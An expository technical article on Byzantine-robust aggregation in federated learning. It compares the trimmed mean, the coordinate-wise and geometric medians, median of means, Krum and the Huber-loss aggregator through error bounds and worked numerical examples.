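# Huber-loss aggregation in Byzantine-robust federated learning and its dependence on the fraction of attacked clients

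## Federated learning and clients that send false updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, such as a phone or a hospital, is called a *client*. It computes from its own data how the model should change and sends only that change, its *update*, to a central *server*. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the terms federated learning, client and server in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind models that learn from the photographs on people's phones and the text people type, which can include passwords.

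Google has since used the technique for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. Groups of hospitals and banks have also built systems, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) estimate that a typical phone application uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, while a federation of organisations usually has between 2 and 100 clients.

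Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot check an update against the data behind it, so a client can send a false one. The model's main protection is the *aggregator*, the function the server uses to combine the updates into one. The usual aggregator is the average, which a single dishonest client can ruin. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) proposes one replacement, which minimises a Huber loss, a function that is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones. No replacement removes the harm entirely. The remaining error grows with the fraction of clients under attack, at a rate that depends on the aggregator.

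### One training round

Suppose m clients hold n data samples each, for a total of N = mn samples. The model's d parameters form a vector w. A loss function f(w, z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on a sample z. The aim of training is to find the parameters w∗ that minimise the expected loss F(w) = E[f(w, Z)], where Z is a random sample from the data distribution. In one simulation, Zhao and colleagues divided N = 10,000 samples of a regression problem with d = 50 parameters among m = 500 clients, so each client had n = 20.

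Training runs in rounds. Round t has four steps:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters wₜ to the clients.
2. Each client i computes the gradient of the loss on its own samples, Gᵢ(wₜ) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(wₜ, Zᵢⱼ). This is a vector of d slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the client's loss rises fastest.
3. Each client sends the server a vector Xᵢ. An honest client sends Xᵢ = Gᵢ(wₜ).
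4. The server combines X₁, …, Xₘ into one vector g(wₜ) and takes a step against it: wₜ₊₁ = Π(wₜ − η g(wₜ)).

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If a step takes the parameters outside the allowed set W, the operator Π moves them to the nearest point in W.

If every client is honest and the server averages their gradients, g(wₜ) equals the gradient over all N samples, and the round is one step of ordinary gradient descent. McMahan and colleagues call this version FedSGD. Their better-known algorithm, Federated Averaging, reduces communication by letting each client take several steps on its own data before reporting back. Zhao and colleagues analyse the version with a single gradient per round and assume all m clients report every round, whereas a real phone system uses a small sample of its devices.

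Deployed systems also differ from this scheme in ways that matter for false updates. In Google's earlier system, phones computed gradients, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation limited what the server could learn about any one upload. This is hard to combine with robust aggregation, because a server that compares updates has to read them individually. In the newer system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and programs inside protected server hardware compute the gradients. A dishonest phone could presumably still upload invented text, but it could no longer choose its gradient freely. The theory of robust aggregation concerns the older arrangement, in which the client computes its own update and can send a different one.

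### The Byzantine attacker

A client may send a wrong vector because of a software fault, a transmission error or corrupted data, or because somebody has taken control of it. Nobody can list all the possible causes in advance, so theorists analyse the worst case. They call a client *Byzantine* if it may send any vector, a term from the "Byzantine generals problem" that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982. The *attacked fraction* ε (also written α or f/n) is the share of clients that are Byzantine, so εm clients may send any vector and the other (1 − ε)m follow the protocol. In the simulation with 500 clients, ε was 0.2, which means 100 attackers.

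Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume that the attacker knows all N samples, the programs that the clients and the server run, and the random bits that the server draws. The attacker can choose a different set of Byzantine clients in each round, and these clients can collude. It cannot tamper with the server or alter the data stored on the clients, though the clients it controls can lie about their data. Few real attackers would know this much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also covers every weaker one, as well as accidental faults.

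Against the average, one Byzantine client is enough. Let client m be the attacker, and let U be any vector that it would like the server to adopt. It sends

Xₘ = mU − (X₁ + … + Xₘ₋₁), and then (X₁ + … + Xₘ)/m = U.

If nine of ten clients report a slope of 1, the tenth can bring the average to −5 by sending −59. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one client can give any linear combination of the updates with non-zero weights whatever value it chooses, so weighting clients by the size of their data sets does not help. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging over a random subset of clients does not help either, because the attacker has the server's random bits.

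A server can easily notice and discard a report of −59 among nine reports of 1, but attacks with unremarkable numbers are harder to deal with. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines. On two of the machines (5%), they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9. Those machines then computed their gradients normally. Under plain averaging, the attack lowered test accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% without any extreme values.

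### Estimating a mean from contaminated data

How well a server can defend against such attacks depends on how similar the honest updates are. Client data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when every client's samples come independently from the same distribution. This is roughly true when a company shuffles one large photo collection and divides it among the machines in its datacentre, because each machine then holds a representative sample of the whole.

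Data are *non-i.i.d.*, or heterogeneous, when the clients' distributions differ. On phone keyboards, for example, some groups of users favour emoji that others never use, so no single phone represents the population. Institutions also hold different data because they specialise. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that researchers fine-tuned across four US supercomputers, with the chemistry tasks divided by site, so that one machine held reaction chemistry and another held molecular property prediction. In a separate project, three national laboratories split recent scientific preprints evenly among themselves, which is probably much closer to the i.i.d. case.

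In the i.i.d. case, with the parameters fixed at some w, each honest vector is an average of n independent gradients, each with mean ∇F(w), and it typically lies at a distance of order √(d/n) from that mean. The server receives, without labels, (1 − ε)m honest vectors drawn from the same distribution and εm vectors that the attacker chose after inspecting the honest ones. Estimating ∇F(w) from this mixture is the problem of estimating a mean from contaminated data, which statisticians studied long before federated learning existed.

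Estimating a mean under attack is itself a special case of federated learning. Yin and colleagues observe that if the loss is the squared distance f(w, z) = ‖w − z‖², the minimiser w∗ is the mean of the data. Any limit on how accurately the mean can be estimated under attack therefore also limits federated learning in general, and their paper proves one such limit.

Training does add a difficulty that a single estimate lacks. The clients use the same N samples in every round, so after the first round the parameters wₜ depend on those samples and on whatever the attacker has sent so far. An error bound for one fixed w, chosen in advance, would not apply to them. Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both get around this by proving bounds that hold for all parameters at once. Zhao and colleagues do the same, and define the *aggregation error* as

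Δ = sup ‖g(w) − ∇F(w)‖,

where the supremum runs over every strategy of the attacker and every w in W. Δ is thus the furthest that any attack, at any point of training, can push the aggregator's output from the true gradient.

With non-i.i.d. data, the honest clients' vectors have different means, so they stay apart however many samples each client collects. A Byzantine client can then pass for an honest client with unusual data. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) conclude in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that the error cannot be bounded without some assumption about how much honest clients can differ.

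### From aggregation error to model error

A small Δ means that the server steps in nearly the right direction each time. It remains to show that these small errors do not pile up over thousands of rounds. The cleanest case, which Zhao and colleagues prove in an appendix, requires two properties of the expected loss F. It is μ-*strongly convex* if it curves upward at least as much as a parabola does:

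F(v) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖v − w‖² for all v and w.

A function is L-*smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. We also assume that the set W is convex and contains w∗, that ∇F(w∗) = 0, and that η ≤ 1/L. The distance from the optimum after t rounds is eₜ = ‖wₜ − w∗‖.

Returning to a convex set that contains w∗ never increases the distance to w∗, so the operator Π can only help. By the triangle inequality,

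eₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖wₜ − η∇F(wₜ) − w∗‖ + η‖g(wₜ) − ∇F(wₜ)‖ ≤ ‖wₜ − η∇F(wₜ) − w∗‖ + ηΔ.

The remaining norm is the distance after a step with the exact gradient. Its square is

eₜ² − 2η⟨∇F(wₜ), wₜ − w∗⟩ + η²‖∇F(wₜ)‖².

Strong convexity, with v = w∗, makes the inner product at least F(wₜ) − F(w∗) + (μ/2)eₜ². Smoothness makes ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² at most 2L(F(wₜ) − F(w∗)). Together they bound the square by

(1 − ημ)eₜ² − 2η(1 − ηL)(F(wₜ) − F(w∗)) ≤ (1 − ημ)eₜ²,

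where the last step uses η ≤ 1/L. Since √(1 − x) ≤ 1 − x/2, setting ρ = ημ/2 gives the recursion

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ρ)eₜ + ηΔ.

Each round shrinks the old distance by a fixed proportion and adds at most ηΔ. Applying the recursion t times produces a geometric series, 1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + …, whose sum is at most 1/ρ. Hence

eₜ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ e₀ + ηΔ/ρ = (1 − ρ)ᵗ e₀ + 2Δ/μ.

The first term vanishes as training goes on. With η = 1/L and L/μ = 10, for instance, it halves about every 14 rounds. The remaining distance from the optimum is at most 2Δ/μ. The learning rate cancels out of this bound, so neither smaller steps nor more rounds will reduce it.

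A tighter proof could not remove the term. Suppose that F(w) = (μ/2)‖w − w∗‖² and that the attacker shifts the aggregate by a constant vector of length Δ. The shifted gradient is then zero at a distance of Δ/μ from w∗, and gradient descent converges to that point. The bound is therefore within a factor of two of the error that an attacker with that much influence can cause.

Weaker assumptions on F give weaker guarantees, again in terms of Δ. If F is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, and W is a ball around w∗ whose radius is twice the initial distance e₀, Zhao and colleagues show that with η = 1/L the excess loss F(wₜ) − F(w∗) is at most 16e₀Δ after Le₀/Δ rounds. For a smooth non-convex F, the case that covers most neural networks, the smallest gradient norm ‖∇F(wₜ)‖ over the first 2L(F(w₀) − F(w∗))/Δ² rounds is at most √2·Δ, provided that gradients are bounded and W is large enough.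 This guarantees only that training passes near a flat point of the loss, which may belong to a poor model.

These arguments depend on the aggregator only through its error Δ. Yin and colleagues had already obtained the same bound, 2Δ/μ, for two other aggregators, each with its own Δ. Gaucher and colleagues treat training under attack as gradient descent with inexact gradients. For strongly convex losses, they find that standard results from the large literature on that subject give the best achievable final error up to a constant factor. Two aggregators can therefore be compared on Δ alone, and halving Δ halves the bound on the final distance from the optimum.

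## The median, the trimmed mean and other robust rules

An aggregator keeps its error Δ small only if a minority of clients cannot move the output far from the honest reports. Most rules proposed before the Huber aggregator either rank the reports or compare the distances between them. To illustrate how they behave, suppose ten clients each report one slope. The eight honest clients report 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0, and two attackers both report 100. The mean of all ten is 20.8.

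To compute the *coordinate-wise median*, the server sorts the m reported numbers for each of the d coordinates separately and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if m is even. Here the middle two are 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.05.

The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* has one parameter, the trimming share β. In each coordinate, the server drops the βm largest and βm smallest numbers and averages the other (1 − 2β)m. With β = 0.2, it drops 0.6, 0.8 and both 100s, and the remaining six numbers average 1.1.

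Sending 100 instead of 1.4 does not raise either rule's output any further. Neither output can fall when a client raises its report, so two attackers can raise the median to at most 1.05 and the trimmed mean to at most 1.1 in this example. By sending −100, they could lower the median to 0.95 and the trimmed mean to 0.9.

The coordinate-wise median can lie outside the convex hull of the vectors that clients send. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is outside the triangle with those three vectors as its corners.

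### The error of the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues proved error rates for both rules with i.i.d. data. For the trimmed mean, they consider one coordinate and assume that β ≥ ε, so the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. Let t be the distance between the average of the honest values and the true gradient, and let s be the largest distance between any honest value and the true gradient.

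Every attacker's value that survives trimming lies within the range of the honest values. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) explains that a Byzantine value above every honest one must be among the top εm values, which trimming removes. The same argument applies to values below every honest one. Each surviving attacker's value is therefore at most s from the truth.

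The sum of the surviving values therefore differs from an all-honest sum in two ways. It lacks the honest values that the server dropped, of which there are at most 2βm, and it includes at most βm attackers. Each of these contributes at most s, and dividing by the (1 − 2β)m surviving values gives

|trimmed mean − true gradient| ≤ (t + 3βs)/(1 − 2β).

In the example, t = 0, s = 0.4 and β = 0.2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual error is 0.1.

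It remains to find the size of t and s. The honest average uses nearly all N samples, so t is of order 1/√N. A single client's average has an error of order 1/√n. The worst of m clients does somewhat worse, but if the gradients are *sub-exponential*, meaning that their tails fall at least as fast as an exponential, the worst error is larger only by a factor of about √(log m). With β set to a fixed multiple of ε, the error of the trimmed mean is thus of order

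ε/√n + 1/√N,

leaving out logarithms and the dependence on d. The first term is the attackers' contribution and the second is the ordinary sampling error, which would be there without them.

The bound also has to hold in every coordinate and for every w in W. Yin and colleagues lay a fine grid over W, apply the bound at each grid point, and use the smoothness of the loss to cover the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, which multiplies the error by about √d. Combining the coordinates multiplies it by another √d, so the full bound grows in proportion to d.

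No algorithm can improve on ε/√n + 1/√N by more than constants and logarithms, as a later section explains. The trimmed mean also does well under other assumptions. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) shows that a simple variant of it is as accurate as any rule can be when the data have heavy tails and an adversary corrupts some of them. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that the trimmed mean is order-optimal by a different measure that allows clients' data to differ.

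### The median and its extra term

The median needs weaker assumptions. In place of sub-exponential tails, Yin and colleagues require only that the gradients have bounded variance and bounded *absolute skewness*. For a random number X this is γ = E|X − E[X]|³ / Var(X)^(3/2). The rate they prove is

ε/√n + 1/√N + 1/n.

The first term comes from the attackers' effect on the median's rank among the honest values. In the example, the median of the honest reports lies between the fourth and fifth, and the two attackers move it to between the fifth and sixth. In general, εm attackers on one side shift the median by εm/2 ranks. The honest values are concentrated near the centre, within a width of order 1/√n, so this shift changes the output by about ε/√n.

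The third term is present even without attackers. Each honest client sends the average of n sample gradients, and the median of such averages need not equal their mean. Suppose single gradients follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail. The average of 20 of them has a median of about 0.983, so a server that takes the median over a large number of honest clients will get a value near 0.983 instead of 1. Adding more clients makes the output vary less but does not move it closer to 1. For this distribution, the gap is about 1/(3n).

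The bound for a single coordinate shows how the pieces fit together. If σ is the standard deviation of one sample's gradient, then with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2u) the error of the median is at most

C · (σ/√n) · (ε + √(u/((1 − ε)m)) + 0.4748 γ/√n).

Each term in the last bracket is a fraction of the ranks. Attackers can shift the median by a fraction ε, and random sampling of the honest clients shifts it by a fraction of order 1/√m. The last term comes from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds how far the distribution of an average of n samples can be from a normal distribution, whose median and mean coincide. Skewness therefore acts like an additional attacked fraction of order 1/√n, and multiplying it by σ/√n gives the 1/n term. The constant C is about 4 when the bracket is at most 1/3 and grows without limit as the bracket approaches 1/2.

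This bound is pessimistic for well-behaved data. Absolute skewness is never below 1, even for a symmetric distribution, so the bound keeps its 1/n term even when the median has no such bias. The constants can also be very loose. For a linear regression with features of ±1, Yin and colleagues prove that γ is at most 480. With that value, the bracket stays below 1/2 only if each client holds more than 200,000 samples, so the theorem is better evidence of how the error scales than of its size.

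In *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021) obtained the same dependence on ε, n and m for both rules, using an algorithm designed to need fewer communication rounds. They also attribute the 1/n term to skewness. Their method requires one machine the server knows to be honest.

### The geometric median and the median of means

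The *geometric median* of the vectors X₁, …, Xₘ is the point y that minimises the sum of distances ‖y − X₁‖ + … + ‖y − Xₘ‖. Minimising the sum of squared distances instead gives the average. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and in the example any point between 1.0 and 1.1 is a minimiser. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median does not depend on the choice of axes.

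Chen and colleagues use a property of the geometric median that resembles a majority vote. If at least a fraction 1 − α of the vectors lie within a distance r of some point, with α < 1/2, then the geometric median lies within 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) · r of that point. For α = 0.2 the factor is about 2.7. This guarantee is weak because r is the error of a typical client, about √(d/n), which does not shrink as more clients join. Even with no attackers, it therefore ensures only about the accuracy of one client.

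Chen and colleagues use the *geometric median of means* to recover some of the benefit of averaging. They divide the m clients into k batches, average the vectors within each batch, and take the geometric median of the k averages. The result is the plain average when k = 1 and the geometric median when k = m.

One attacker can spoil a batch, so q = εm attackers can spoil q batches, and k must exceed 2q for the clean batches to form a majority. In the example q is 2, so the server needs at least five batches. If they are {0.6, 0.8}, {0.9, 1.0}, {1.0, 1.1}, {1.2, 100} and {1.4, 100}, the averages are 0.7, 0.95, 1.05, 50.6 and 50.7. Their median is 1.05, the largest of the clean averages. With 2q + 1 batches and one attacker in each of q of them, the attackers can always force the output to the largest or smallest clean average.

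The error is therefore about that of a single batch average, which is of order √(k/N) in each coordinate because a batch holds N/k samples. With k close to 2q = 2εm, this becomes √(2ε/n), so the error grows with √ε instead of ε. The relative difference is greatest when attackers are few. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, ten times as large as ε.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the growth of their bound with k might be an artifact of their proof, and they were partly right. If every client forms its own batch, the attackers spoil only a share ε of the batches instead of nearly half, and the coordinate-wise median then has a term of ε/√n by the rank argument of Yin and colleagues. However, averages over smaller batches are more skewed. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) proves that the median of means is sub-optimal for sub-exponential distributions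 in general, but optimal for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the Gaussian. This is consistent with skewness being the obstacle.

### 500 clients with 20 samples each

The simulation by Zhao and colleagues uses m = 500, n = 20 and ε = 0.2, so ε/√n is 0.045, 1/√N is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.05. The table compares the guarantees for one coordinate, in standard deviations of a single sample's gradient, and omits constants and logarithms.

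| Rule | Rate | Value | Assumption on gradients | Needs a bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, β = ε | ε/√n + 1/√N | 0.055 | Sub-exponential | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | ε/√n + 1/√N + 1/n | 0.105 | Bounded variance and skewness | No |
| Geometric median of means | √(ε/n) + 1/√N | 0.11 | Sub-exponential | Yes |
| Geometric median | 1/√n | 0.22 | Sub-exponential | No |

The 1/n term makes up almost half of the median's figure. It exceeds the sampling error 1/√N exactly when there are more clients than samples per client (n < m). If the same 10,000 samples were split among 50 clients, 200 each, 1/n would be 0.005 and the median would be nearly as good as the trimmed mean. The term is mainly a problem for phones, which can number in the thousands and may hold little data each. It is negligible for a few dozen hospitals with thousands of records each.

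These figures do not predict which rule will perform best on a particular problem. For the exponential gradients above, the true bias of the median at n = 20 is 0.017, about a third of 1/n. In Zhao and colleagues' regression, the median performed better than the trimmed mean against an attack aimed at the trimmed mean. One likely reason is that the gradients become symmetric as the model approaches the optimum, which removes the median's bias.

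### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues instead had the server choose one of the vectors it receives. Two attackers can defeat a rule that picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. In the ten-client example, if one attacker sends 100, the second can send 12, the average of the remaining nine reports. The average of all ten is then also 12, and the server picks 12 because the average minimizes the sum of squared distances. If the first attacker sends 1,000 instead, the second can make the server pick 112.

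*Krum* ignores the distant vectors. Each vector's score is the sum of squared distances to its m − q − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server adopts the vector with the lowest score. The rule requires 2q + 2 < m. In the example, with both attackers at 100, each score covers six neighbours. The reports 0.9 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.25, and the server breaks the tie by client number. The two reports of 1.0 score 0.26. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a variant that counts one more neighbour, which selects 1.0 in this example.

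Krum's guarantee differs in kind from those in the table. Blanchard and colleagues assume that clients draw fresh data in every round, so they give no error rate for a fixed N. They prove that Krum's expected output points roughly in the direction of the true gradient if the gradient is large enough relative to the noise. For 500 clients and 100 attackers, their formula requires a gradient about 167 times as long as the typical deviation of an honest vector. Near the optimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the condition fails. The requirement also becomes stricter as clients are added. Even with no attackers, the factor is √(2m) for m clients, or about 32 for 500 clients.

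Krum has difficulty partly because it returns a single client's vector instead of an average. With many parameters, every honest vector is far from the mean in some direction. For d = 50 parameters and n = 20 samples per client, the typical distance √(d/n) is about 1.6, whereas the average of all 10,000 samples would be within about 0.07 of the mean.

*MultiKrum* averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors, whereas Krum takes only one, and practitioners usually prefer MultiKrum. In the example, averaging the eight lowest-scoring vectors gives exactly 1.0. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust and improved the bounds for Krum. Krum's worst-case error, relative to the spread of the honest vectors, does not vanish even when there are few attackers.

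Krum is also slower than the coordinate-wise rules because it compares every pair of vectors, which takes 124,750 comparisons for 500 clients. The time to compute a coordinate-wise median grows only in proportion to m. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) notes that the coordinate-wise median also suits a model split across several servers, because each server can process its own coordinates without communicating with the others.

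### Choosing how much to trim

The trimmed mean works only if the server sets β to at least ε. If the server trims 10% from each end in the example, it removes only one of the two attackers' values, and the output is 13.4. The attackers can make the output as large as they like by both sending larger numbers, because the server still removes only one.

If the server underestimates the number of attackers, the damage can build up over training. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) constructs an example of this in which every honest client has the loss w²/2, which is smallest at w = 0. In each round the attackers upload a value larger than any honest one. Trimming removes only some of these values, and the rest drive the model away from zero.

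If a server trims heavily to be safe, its guarantee depends on β instead of ε. Suppose that 1% of the 500 clients are attackers. The rate is 0.012 with β = 0.01 but 0.055 with β = 0.2, the same as if 20% of the clients were attackers. The divisor 1 − 2β in the bound also shrinks as β grows, and raising β from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the bound on the attackers' contribution six times as large.

Over-trimming often does less harm than the bound allows. In the ten-client example, trimming 30% gives 1.075 and trimming 40% gives 1.05, both closer to the true value than the 1.1 from trimming 20%. The honest reports there are symmetric around 1.0, and at 40% only the middle two values remain, so the trimmed mean equals the median. With skewed gradients, heavier trimming introduces the median's bias. It also discards honest information. For normally distributed reports and no attackers, the median of many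 clients' reports has a variance about 57% higher than that of their mean.

The median of means and Krum also need an estimate of q, which sets the number of batches in the median of means and the number of neighbours in Krum. Chen and colleagues assume that the server can estimate q from statistics on past failures. Such records may help predict crashes and hardware faults, but they are of little use in predicting the actions of an attacker who has behaved honestly until now.

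## How the Huber-loss aggregator works

An attacker can move the mean without limit, and the median is biased when gradients are skewed. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber looked for an estimator between the two. He wanted to estimate the centre of a normal distribution of known spread when most observations come from it but a known fraction ε come from some other distribution.

Huber considered estimates s that minimise a sum ρ(x₁ − s) + … + ρ(xₘ − s) for some function ρ. The choice ρ(u) = u²/2 gives the mean and ρ(u) = |u| gives the median. He proved that the function with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples is quadratic near zero and linear further out:

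φ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ T, and φ(u) = T|u| − T²/2 if |u| > T.

This function is the *Huber loss*, and T is its *threshold*. At |u| = T both pieces have the value T²/2 and the slope T, so they join smoothly. In Huber's problem the best threshold falls as contamination rises, from about 1.95 standard deviations at ε = 0.01 to about 0.86 at ε = 0.2.

Huber's optimality result does not carry over to federated learning. He mainly considered contamination that is symmetric around the centre, which makes the estimate noisier but does not shift it. Byzantine clients can all send updates that lie on the same side of the centre. The federated rule therefore needs its own analysis and its own way of setting T. Zhao and colleagues set T based on the spread of the honest updates, not on ε.

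### From numbers to vectors

Huber's loss applies to single numbers, while clients send vectors. Zhao and colleagues apply φ to the Euclidean distance between a candidate s and each update. Their aggregator is

g(w) = the point s that minimises n₁φ₁(‖s − X₁‖) + … + nₘφₘ(‖s − Xₘ‖),

where nᵢ is the number of samples that client i holds and φᵢ is the Huber loss with threshold Tᵢ. Clients with more data get more weight and a smaller threshold, because their honest updates should lie closer to the truth. If all clients hold equally many samples, the weights drop out and one threshold serves everyone. The server then minimises

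h(s) = φ(‖s − X₁‖) + … + φ(‖s − Xₘ‖).

A server could instead apply Huber's original estimator to each coordinate separately, as with the coordinate-wise median. An attacker could then exert a force of T in every coordinate, for a total of T√d, which is about 7T when d = 50. With the Euclidean distance, the limit is T for the whole vector, and the result does not depend on the choice of axes.

### How hard each client pulls

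The gradient of ‖s − Xᵢ‖ with respect to s is the unit vector that points from Xᵢ to s. By the chain rule, client i adds this unit vector to ∇h, multiplied by the slope of φ. That slope equals the distance up to T and stays at T beyond it. To reduce h, the server moves s against the gradient, so client i in effect pulls s towards its own update with the force

pᵢ(s) = min(1, T/‖Xᵢ − s‖) · (Xᵢ − s).

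The length of pᵢ(s) is the distance ‖Xᵢ − s‖ or T, whichever is smaller. Each update acts on s like a spring whose tension grows in proportion to its length until that length reaches T, then stays constant.

Since φ is convex and increases with distance, h is convex, and s minimises it exactly when the pulls cancel:

p₁(s) + … + pₘ(s) = 0.

In the ten-client example, with both attackers at 100 and T = 0.2, the aggregate is s = 1.08 because the upward and downward forces balance there. The reports 0.6 and 0.8 are more than 0.2 below s, so each pulls down with force 0.2. The reports 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 pull down with 0.18, 0.08 and 0.08, bringing the downward total to 0.74. The reports 1.1 and 1.2 pull up with 0.02 and 0.12, and 1.4 and the two attackers pull up with 0.2 each, which also adds up to 0.74.

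*Clipping* moves every report that is more than T from s to the nearest point at distance T and leaves the others unchanged. The pulls cancel exactly when s is the mean of the clipped reports. For T = 0.2, the clipped reports are 0.88, 0.88, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.28, 1.28 and 1.28, and their mean is 1.08. Unlike the trimmed mean, which drops extreme reports, the Huber aggregator keeps them at distance T from s.

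The table shows the result for several thresholds, first with both attackers at 100 and then with both at a million.

| T | Output, attackers at 100 | Output, attackers at 1,000,000 | Honest reports farther than T from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 26.0 | 0 |

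For T up to 10, the attackers gain nothing by moving their values from 100 to a million, because each attacker's pull on the aggregate is already at its maximum, T. Likewise, with vectors, an attacker already more than T from the aggregate gains nothing by moving further out in the same direction.

The threshold T controls how much harm the attackers can do. Once T is above about 0.53, all eight honest reports lie within T of the output s, so their pulls add up to 8(1 − s). The attackers contribute 2T, and setting the total pull to zero gives s = 1 + T/4. With T = 10, the output is 3.5, far outside the honest range. This cannot happen with the median, or with a trimmed mean that trims enough. The protection therefore depends on choosing T to suit the spread of the honest updates.

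Attackers can also move the aggregate as far with moderate values as with extreme ones. With T = 1, two reports of 2.25 raise the aggregate to 1.25, as do two reports of a million. With T = 0.2, reports of 1.28 have the same effect as extreme ones, though they are less extreme than the honest report of 1.4. Zhao and colleagues use this idea in an attack on their own rule, in which each attacker shifts its true gradient by a vector of length T.

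### Between the mean and the geometric median

The aggregator equals the plain mean when T is large enough that every update lies within T of the mean. Every pull is then Xᵢ − s, and these differences sum to zero when s is the mean. With the attackers at 100, this happens once T reaches 79.2, the distance from 100 to the overall mean of 20.8. With the attackers at a million, T would have to be about 800,000, which is why the two entries for T = 100 differ.

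As T approaches 0, the aggregator approaches the geometric median. Dividing h by T does not change where its minimum lies, and φ(u)/T never differs from the distance u by more than T/2. As T shrinks, h/T therefore approaches the sum of distances, which the geometric median minimizes.

In the ten-client example, every value from 1.0 to 1.1 is a median. For T below 0.05, every point between 1.0 + T and 1.1 − T minimises h, because five clients pull equally in each direction. Such ties can occur only when no update lies within T of the minimiser, because an update that close makes h curve upward there in every direction, so the minimiser is unique.

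Zhao and colleagues say they chose this loss because an intermediate T can avoid both the mean's lack of protection and the median's bias. Without the attackers, the eight honest clients in the example would produce exactly 1.0 for any T of at least 0.4, because all their reports lie within 0.4 of their mean. Skewness would then not bias the aggregator, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, show how far a median can be from the true mean even without an attack. Suppose an odd number of clients each report +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many clients there are. If three clients report +1 and two report −1, the median is +1, while the Huber aggregator with T = 1.2 or more returns the mean of the reports, 0.2.

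They also tested a more realistic case with no attackers. They used an unbalanced version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, in which each class was half as common as the one before. They shuffled the images among 16 machines, and each machine computed gradients from one image at a time. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, so the two most common classes dominated the centre of the distribution. Training with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, roughly the share of those two classes. The trimmed mean and *centered clipping*, which is closely related to the Huber aggregator, were not limited to this accuracy.

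### Computing the aggregate

The balance of pulls has no closed-form solution in general, but it suggests an algorithm. Write wᵢ = min(1, T/‖Xᵢ − s‖) for the weight of client i. The pulls cancel when the sum of wᵢ(Xᵢ − s) is zero, which means that s is a weighted average:

s = (w₁X₁ + … + wₘXₘ)/(w₁ + … + wₘ).

The weights depend on s, so the server alternates between the two. Zhao and colleagues adapted this procedure from Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median:

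1. Choose a starting point c₀.
2. Compute the distance from the current point cₖ to each update.
3. Give weight 1 to every update within T of cₖ, and weight T/‖Xᵢ − cₖ‖ to every other update.
4. Take the weighted average of the updates as cₖ₊₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the point stops moving.

In the example with T = 1, if the server starts from the corrupted mean of 20.8, all ten reports are more than 1 away from it. The honest reports get weights of about 0.05 and the attackers' reports about 0.013, so the weighted average is 6.83. The next three passes give 2.53, 1.41 and 1.25, the last of which matches the answer to two decimals. If the attackers report a million, the starting mean is about 200,000 and the server needs eleven passes.

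Each pass reads every coordinate of every update a fixed number of times, so it takes on the order of md operations. With 500 clients and 50 parameters, md is 25,000. Krum would compare 124,750 pairs of updates, which involves about 6.2 million coordinate comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues say that the iteration converges quickly in almost all practical cases, though theory does not guarantee this in general. They say Beck and Sabach's analysis of Weiszfeld's algorithm carries over with minor changes. Under some assumptions, the number of passes is at most proportional to 1/a for an error tolerance a, so the total computation is of order md/a.

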